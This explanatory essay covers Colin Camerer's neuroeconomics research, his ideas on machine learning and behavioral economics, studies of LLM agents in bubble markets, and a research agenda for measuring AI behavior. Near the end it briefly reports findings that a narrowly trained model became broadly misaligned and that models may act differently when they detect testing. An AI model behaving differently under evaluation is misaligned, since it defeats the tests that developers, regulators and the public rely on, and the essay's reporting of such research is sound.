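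Traders also differed in how they acted on these signals. Those whose buying rose most with accumbens activity earned less (a correlation of −.52). Among the highest earners, activity in the anterior insula peaked 5 to 10 rounds before the price did, about when they began to sell. The lowest earners had no such peak. The researchers sorted traders by their earnings after the markets had closed, and nobody has shown that insula activity could identify the high earners in advance. A review, *How Neurobiology Elucidates the Role of Emotions in Financial Decision-Making*, therefore goes too far in concluding that this activity could be used to predict who would sell in time.

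### How long a habit takes to form

Estimates of how long habits take to form have mostly relied on asking people. One influential study had 82 volunteers rate a new behavior every day for 12 weeks, but its model fit the data well for only 39 of them. Buyalskaya, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation?*, instead used electronic records containing more than 12 million observations of gym attendance and 40 million of hospital hand-washing. According to the Chen Institute's *No Magic Number for Time It Takes to Form Habits*, the data covered over 30,000 gymgoers across four years and over 3,000 hospital workers across nearly 100 shifts.

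Camerer and his co-authors fitted a separate statistical model to each person using LASSO, a method that discards variables that add little to the prediction. Among gymgoers, 69 percent were more likely to go on the same days each week. The researchers then tracked how predictable each person became and treated the habit as formed when predictability leveled off. This took about six months on average for the gym, according to Caltech's *No magic number for time it takes to form habits*, but only weeks for hand-washing.

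It is less clear whether these are habits in the psychologist's sense. A person who deliberately plans to exercise every Monday is also predictable, and the records contain no measure of automatic behavior. Some hospital workers may also have had the habit before their badges began recording it. The usual laboratory test is whether an animal keeps performing an action after the reward has lost its value. In the supplement, *Context-sensitivity of behavior in field data*, the researchers looked for similar persistence when rewards changed naturally and found no evidence of it. However, more predictable gymgoers responded less to a program that paid people to exercise, as a theory of habit implies.

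### Can brain data test an economic theory?

The best-known attack on neuroeconomics is *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005), by the economic theorists Gul and Pesendorfer. They argued that an economic model predicts what people will choose from the options they have. Because the model is not about the brain, no finding about the brain can confirm or refute it. In their view, a utility function only summarizes choices, so it would not become false if neuroscientists found nothing in the brain resembling utility.

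Risk aversion is an example, and the lecture slides *The idea of neuroeconomics* compare the two disciplines' accounts of it. Camerer, Loewenstein and Prelec had traced much of it to fear responses in the amygdala. To an economist, a risk-averse person has a concave utility function, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility than the last. This describes which gambles the person accepts, and whether it is true doesn't depend on what the amygdala does.

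The argument is also an answer to Romer's peanut example. If the two women differ in a way that matters to economics, they will choose differently in some situation, such as when somebody offers them money to eat peanuts, and an economist can observe that choice without a brain scanner. A difference that would never affect their choices belongs to psychology.

Gul and Pesendorfer accepted psychology as "inspiration for economic modeling", in a passage quoted by the economics blog Noahpinion (2015). They also thought that standard theory could already describe mistakes. For example, they describe American tourists in London who look the wrong way before crossing the street as facing a subjective constraint on which strategies are feasible.

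Camerer's *The case for mindful economics* replied that the first argument defines economics as the study of choices, and that nobody can debate a definition. He instead defined the field by its subject, as the study of whatever influences important economic choices. He found the point about mistakes more interesting but thought "constraint" was a clumsy translation, since tourists are able to look right. Psychologists call this error a Stroop mistake, in which a practiced response comes before a slower, correct one. Their account predicts that tourists will improve with practice and do worse while talking on the phone, whereas calling the mistake a constraint gives no reason to expect either.

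Gul and Pesendorfer had written that neuroeconomists had no example of brain imaging revealing a parameter of choice. Camerer's best evidence concerned ambiguity aversion, a preference for bets with known odds over bets with unknown ones. In a 2005 study, Ming Hsu, Camerer and others estimated each person's ambiguity aversion from choices and found that it rose with activity in the orbitofrontal cortex. Extending that relationship to zero activity gave an ambiguity-aversion parameter of .85 for people in whom the region does not work, and the choices of patients with damage there then implied .82.

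Gul and Pesendorfer could answer that the scans only suggested the hypothesis, a role they allow, and that the patients' choices tested it. That is logically right, because only choices can refute a theory that predicts nothing else. But economists also have to decide which of many theories to test, and how. About a dozen theories explained the basic evidence on ambiguity, and in decades of research nobody had thought to test these patients until the scans pointed to the region. The line between choices and other evidence may also be less sharp than Gul and Pesendorfer supposed. Burkhard Schipper's paper *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues that standard theory has content that no choice procedure can reveal, and so already depends on other evidence.

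Of the three studies above, the bubble experiment bears most directly on this dispute. It found a variable other than price or information that helped predict what traders did next, which is what Camerer had said neuroscience could provide. But it did not use brain data to refute an economic theory. Prices at more than four times the asset's value already showed that trading was not fully rational, and the scans left several explanations of bubbles possible. The public-goods experiment is good evidence that economists can use brain data, but it does not answer the objection, because the scheme applies standard theory and treats the scan as one more noisy signal. The habit study used no brain data, so it has no bearing on whether such data are valuable.

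### Why few economists followed

In his reply, Camerer conceded that the case for neuroeconomics rested mostly on promise, and that it could not be refuted until enough time had passed to call the promise unfulfilled. Nearly two decades later, in November 2026, Sean Carroll had Camerer on his podcast and introduced the field as one with many striking discoveries and "still a long way to go".

On the CASBS podcast, Camerer said there were 20 to 50 really good neuroscience papers on strategic thinking, but he didn't think fMRI had taught researchers much about it. Most of the results support the step-by-step models that he and others had already built from people's choices. He was finishing a book meant to interest social scientists in the brain, and called it "kind of my last attempt". Its chapter on economic theory that uses brain evidence covers only six or seven papers, because he couldn't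 find more that were clear enough to explain.

Camerer blames the job market more than the science for how few economists enter neuroeconomics. Advisers almost anywhere except Zurich would discourage a graduate student from combining neuroscience and economics, because few economics departments hire neuroeconomists in any given year. He points out that when a department does hire one, such a student would be "the entire job market", whereas 22 others might be graduating with theses on the fashionable topic. He recommends the field to anyone who wants a Nobel prize in 30 or 40 years, because it has so little competition.

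The cost and difficulty of brain scanning cannot fully explain why few economists use it, because they have mostly not taken up eye tracking either. A decent eye tracker costs about $5,000, undergraduates in psychology labs learn to use one, and leading economics journals have published the results. Camerer thinks economists are "allergic to running their own machines".

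## How did he come to write about artificial intelligence, and what does he say?

In September 2017 Camerer spoke at a conference on the economics of artificial intelligence (AI) held by the National Bureau of Economic Research, a network of academic economists in the United States. He had taught neural networks in the 1990s and data analytics more recently, but he did not consider himself an expert on AI. His talk became the chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics*, which came out in 2019 and offers three ideas that he calls "highly speculative".

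All three concern machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in data and uses them to predict new cases. Analysts usually fit a model to one part of the data, the training set, and check it on another part, the test set. A model with enough variables can match the training set almost perfectly, including its chance patterns, and then do worse on the test set than a simpler model would. This is called overfitting. LASSO, the method Camerer later used in his habit study, is one way to limit it. The subject was familiar to him, because he regards the statistical formulas in his 1981 thesis as a primitive form of machine learning.

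### Finding what predicts a choice

Camerer describes textbook economics as predicting choices from prices, information and constraints. Behavioral economics adds variables from neighboring sciences, such as social norms and limited attention. His first idea was to give an algorithm anything measurable, from moods to genes, to see which variables predict choices. On this view, a theory is a hypothesis that a few variables are enough, and comparing its predictions with the algorithm's shows how much it misses, as Fudenberg and Liang did for games.

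His own example was a bargaining experiment he ran with Gideon Nave and Alec Smith. Two players had ten seconds to divide a whole-dollar amount from $1 to $6. Only one of them knew the amount, and the other knew that. Each moved a cursor along a number line to show how much the uninformed player should get. If they didn't reach a deal in time, both got nothing.

Game theory predicts a rate of disagreement for each amount at stake, regardless of what the players do during the ten seconds. The computer also recorded both cursors 40 times a second, and the researchers used these recordings to get variables such as the distance between the cursors and the time since the last concession. An algorithm using only these variables predicted disagreements about as well as one using only the amount at stake, and an algorithm using both did substantially better.

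This is unsurprising late in a round, since players whose cursors are far apart with three seconds left will probably not agree. The early predictions are more interesting, because the cursor data significantly reduced the prediction error from two seconds onward, according to an analysis that Camerer reproduced in his conference draft.

Adding variables does not always improve predictions. Alexander Peysakhovich and Jeffrey Naecker asked 315 people online how much they would pay for various gambles. They then tested algorithms with 175 variables, built from the amounts and probabilities, on answers that had not been used to fit them. The algorithms predicted these answers no better than a version of prospect theory with two parameters, one for how people value money and one for how they distort probabilities. For simple gambles, the theory seems to capture nearly everything that those 175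 variables can predict.

Daniel Kahneman, who commented on the talk, liked this idea. In *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"*, Kahneman (2019) pointed out that psychologists consider a theory confirmed even when it explains very little of the variation in behavior, and treat the rest as noise. He hoped that machine learning would find new hypotheses in that noise.

### Do people overfit?

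Camerer's second idea was that some human judgment looks like machine learning done badly. His main evidence was a 1965 study by Stuart Oskamp, in which 8 clinical psychologists and 24 students read about a real man in four stages. The first stage was three sentences long, and the others added about five pages on his childhood, schooling and later life. After each stage, the readers answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about his personality. Guessing would get 20 percent right.

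| | After the first stage | After all four |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 26% | 28% |
| Readers' confidence in their answers | 33% | 53% |

The psychologists were no more accurate than the students. Camerer compared the widening gap between confidence and accuracy to what happens when an analyst keeps adding variables to a model without a penalty. The model fits the training set better and better, and an analyst who forgets about overfitting will expect it to predict new cases equally well.

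The comparison is loose. Oskamp's readers were not fitting a model to cases with known outcomes, so the study had no exact equivalent of a training set. Overfitting should also eventually make predictions worse, but the readers' predictions stayed about as accurate. Camerer presented the idea as a hypothesis and proposed testing it by collecting human predictions, running machine learning on the same problem with the safeguards deliberately removed, and checking whether the algorithm makes the same mistakes as people.

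He also suggested how people might come to overfit. Suppose an admissions director believes that students who play music do well, and admits a punk drummer who then drops out. She could give music less weight, or she could decide that drummers are an exception and keep her faith in all other musicians. Another director might blame punk instead of drums. Both will feel they have learned something, but they will now agree less often, and neither has corrected the original error.

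"We are born to overfit", Camerer wrote. People hate to ignore information in front of them, even when very little of it is useful, and he thinks this is why admissions committees resist simple formulas. Dawes had reported that one such formula, a couple's rate of lovemaking minus their rate of fighting, correlated .40 with marital happiness in one study and .81 in another. Camerer's favorite example of overfitting is the short, unstructured job interview, including the ones economists used to hold in hotel suites at their annual meeting. He conducted such interviews himself and considers them a waste of time. Interviewers think they are probing a candidate's research, he wrote, but they are probably really asking "Do they belong in my tribe?"

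Kahneman did "not fully agree" with this second idea. He accepted that overfitting could model some human overconfidence, but thought that quite different processes produced it in people and in software. He thought the main problem with human judgment was noise, meaning that people give different answers to the same question on different occasions. He advised replacing people with algorithms whenever possible.

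Camerer's thesis bears on this disagreement, because someone applying an overfitted rule will repeat a mistake that a noisy judge often won't. He estimated there that about 40 percent of the residual is noise, which leaves plenty of room for overfitting. In his slides for the talk, *AI and behavioral economics* (2017), only about a third of the residual is reliable, which leaves less room. Neither figure shows that the reliable part comes from overfitting. The hypothesis still seems open, since a group that has included Camerer called it only "likely" in a November 2026 paper that people handle this problem differently from machine-learning models.

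### Recommendations and personalized prices

The third idea was that companies can use AI either to make up for human limits or to exploit them. Camerer gives recommendations as an example of the helpful use. People can't rank films they have never heard of, though the rational-choice model would require them to. Netflix's data scientists found that a typical member loses interest after 60 to 90 seconds of browsing, having looked at 10 to 20 titles. A good recommendation fills in part of the ranking before the viewer gives up.

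The same kind of inference lets a company estimate the most each customer would pay and charge that amount. Camerer guessed that in many industries this would hurt consumers overall, especially habitual customers, though clever shoppers might gain by imitating people unwilling to pay much. He also expected that people would tolerate large price differences if a firm made small changes to the product or gave a reason that sounded fair. He remembered Kahneman and the economist Richard Thaler joking that a restaurant could charge more on Saturdays if it hired a mariachi band, even if most diners disliked mariachi. These were intuitions based on older research about fairness, and he urged economists to study the question.

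Camerer ended his talk by listing the advantages of machines and of people. Machines had ever-larger training sets and could practice around the clock. People had culture, division of labor and the ability to carry knowledge from one domain to another, whereas a network trained on Go could not play chess. He then asked whether machine learning could do these things too. Large language models, which handle many kinds of task with one network, have since weakened the point about Go and chess.

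### Language models in a bubble market

For his next work on AI, Camerer co-wrote *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025), which tested LLMs in much the same market as his study of brain activity during bubbles. The asset was again worth 14 throughout, but each trader began with 4 shares instead of 6 and, after 3 practice rounds, traded for 30 rounds instead of 50.

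The traders were LLM agents, which are language models set up to make decisions and act. Each round, an agent received the market's history, forecast prices up to ten rounds ahead and placed its orders. It could also write down plans and insights for later rounds. The researchers tested six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Grok 2 and one from Mistral, first in markets where all the traders used the same model and then in markets where they used different ones.

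In human markets of this type, prices often climb to about three times the asset's value and then crash. The agents usually traded near 14, but three of the six models showed something like a bubble. GPT-3.5 pushed prices up without a clear crash, and Mistral and Grok 2 produced modest rises. The agents also ended with more similar portfolios than people do, and most of the models forecast prices more accurately than people.

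All six models date from before February 2025, and newer studies make it hard to generalize from them. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 models in a different market, where six participants do nothing but forecast the price and earn more for accuracy. Their forecasts set the price:

p = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05

Here 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 reflects the interest rate. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is the asset's true value. But if everyone forecasts 100, the price is 98, so a wrong forecast turns out nearly right when everyone shares it. The researchers counted a bubble whenever the price stayed above 300 for at least three rounds. The table gives their results for people and for seven of the models, each in a market made up only of its own kind.

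| Participants | Markets | Share with a bubble | Average overpricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 6 | 100% | 617% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 100% | 325% |
| People | 6 | 83% | 240% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 40% | 212% |
| o3 | 6 | 100% | 142% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 6 | 0% | 26% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6 | 0% | 1% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 6 | 0% | 0% |

Of the 15 models, five produced bubbles and three priced the asset at or very near 60. The other seven avoided bubbles, but most of their forecasts were biased. Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles form only when a model is good enough to extrapolate a trend but not good enough to work out the asset's true value.

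Even the best models did not always forecast the true value. When the researchers put one Gemini-3-Flash agent among five Qwen3-14B agents, it stopped forecasting 60, began predicting what the others would forecast, and earned more than they did. It also made the bubbles sharper. Its attempt to predict the other agents' forecasts resembles the thinking in Camerer's cognitive hierarchy model.

These results are compatible with the 2025 study, because following a trend is profitable in a forecasting market but riskier when the experimenters will buy back every share for 14. But they show that "textbook-rational" trading is not a general trait of LLMs. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports nearly the opposite of Camerer's result. In double auctions, where buyers and sellers both post offers, markets of LLM agents converged on the competitive equilibrium less well than human markets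 did.

### Stand-ins for human subjects

Henning, Camerer and their co-authors concluded in 2025 that researchers should be cautious about using LLMs in place of people in experimental finance, even for pilot studies. A year later, Henning and Camerer were much more optimistic. In *Synthetic AI Agents for Experimental Social Science* (2026), they argue that AI agents trained or prompted to resemble people could let researchers try out many experiments quickly and run only the most promising ones on human subjects. The two positions are compatible if tuning can make the agents behave enough like people, and the pair were already looking for prompts that would move their trading agents in that direction.

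They cite several successes. In one study, GPT-4's predictions for 70 survey experiments correlated .91 with the human results. In another, agents modeled on 1,000 real people reproduced answers to a large US survey with 85 percent accuracy.

After one team reported that LLMs could reproduce human moral judgments, Sarah Schröder and colleagues made small changes to the wording of the scenarios. The models' answers shifted more than people's did, and Schröder's team called LLMs "useful but fundamentally unreliable tools". Henning and Camerer call this pessimism "a myopic mistake". They argue that people improving AI can use a list of its flaws to decide what to fix, and that fixes take months or years instead of decades. In June 2025, another critical paper showed that LLMs predicted human play in some games poorly. Less than three months later, a reply reported good predictions using better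 prompts.

The speed of improvement is a good reason not to dismiss the method. But a researcher who wants to use AI subjects today needs to know whether they are reliable for a particular question, and Schröder's result is relevant to that.

Later work supports Henning and Camerer's expectation about tuning, at least for familiar games. In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026) gave an LLM short profiles such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5, Risk Aversion: 4 out of 5" and had it play ten roles in classic economic games. They compared its choices with 119,147 decisions by 78,657 people. Profiles with only three traits (risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust) closely matched how people played. Profiles fitted to someone's choices in some games also predicted that person's choices in others. The method still needs human data to choose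 the profiles, and Jackson and colleagues warn that a good fit does not show that the traits actually motivate people.

Henning and Camerer's most ambitious proposal is for "out-of-this-world" experiments, which nobody could run on people. They suggest simulating how ancient Athenians traded, how a bubble develops over 1,000 rounds, or whether a million agents would join a revolution. They also cite work on AI agents representing six small-scale societies, which could help researchers decide where to travel for fieldwork like Camerer's study of 15 such societies. The fieldwork proposal is easier to defend because researchers would eventually check the simulation against real people, which they can't do for ancient Athens.

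The two concede that present models have many limitations. LLMs can be "hyper-rational", and although they evaluate risks much as people do, they discount future rewards far more steeply. Their training data reflect dominant cultures. In one study, only a model fine-tuned for the task coded open-ended survey answers satisfactorily. In another, AI working alone could not reliably reproduce complex analyses from published social science.

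### A behavioral science of AI

Camerer seems to have made no public statement of his own about catastrophic risk from AI, its regulation or its effect on jobs. The closest is *AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a research agenda that grew out of a workshop at CASBS in spring 2025 and presents the views of a group. The August 2025 version has 19 authors, including Camerer and the economists Matthew Jackson and Erik Brynjolfsson, and Caltech is still listed as an affiliation on the November 2026 draft.

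The group proposes to assess AI systems as economists assess people, by watching what they choose. A researcher can give a model a series of decisions about sharing money, taking risks or cooperating, and work out what objective would best explain its choices. Economists call this approach revealed preference, and Camerer had spent years trying to supplement it with brain data. The group uses it because companies keep their code and training data secret, so outsiders can often observe only a model's behavior. When a model's internal workings are open to inspection, the group recommends examining those too.

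Several things make an LLM harder to measure than a person. It may answer the same question differently each time, so researchers should report the distribution of answers and try many wordings. The company may change the model between tests without telling anyone. One model can also have several patterns of behavior. When researchers trained a model on a single narrow task, its answers to unrelated questions became broadly misaligned. A model may also act differently if it detects that it is being tested. Finally, its training data may already include descriptions of the experiment, which could affect any study that gives LLMs a well-known economics experiment, including Camerer's trading study.

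The group cites "doomsday scenarios that one cannot ignore" and unexpected behavior by swarms of AI agents as reasons to develop such tests. They want developers, regulators and the public to be able to detect harmful behavior before a system is released. As possible responses, they consider limits on how people use AI and on its training data. They argue for better measurement and give no probability of a catastrophe, so it would be a stretch to cite the passage as Camerer's own estimate of the danger.

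On jobs, *AI Behavioral Science* warns of "unusually widespread displacement". For the medium term, it relies on the principle of comparative advantage. Even if AI becomes better than people at every task, it will not be free, so wages and prices will adjust so that employers still hire people for the tasks where their disadvantage is smallest. This argument implies that some work will remain, but not that wages will stay above any particular level.

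Economists disagree widely about the size of the change. The group cites one model in which automation by current AI adds less than one percentage point to economic growth over a decade, and others in which growth becomes much faster because AI speeds up scientific discovery. The group wants researchers to identify the occupations and regions most at risk, so that governments can prepare through taxes, regulation and education. It also favors AI that makes workers more productive over AI that replaces them, but acknowledges that competitive economies give firms little incentive to make that choice.
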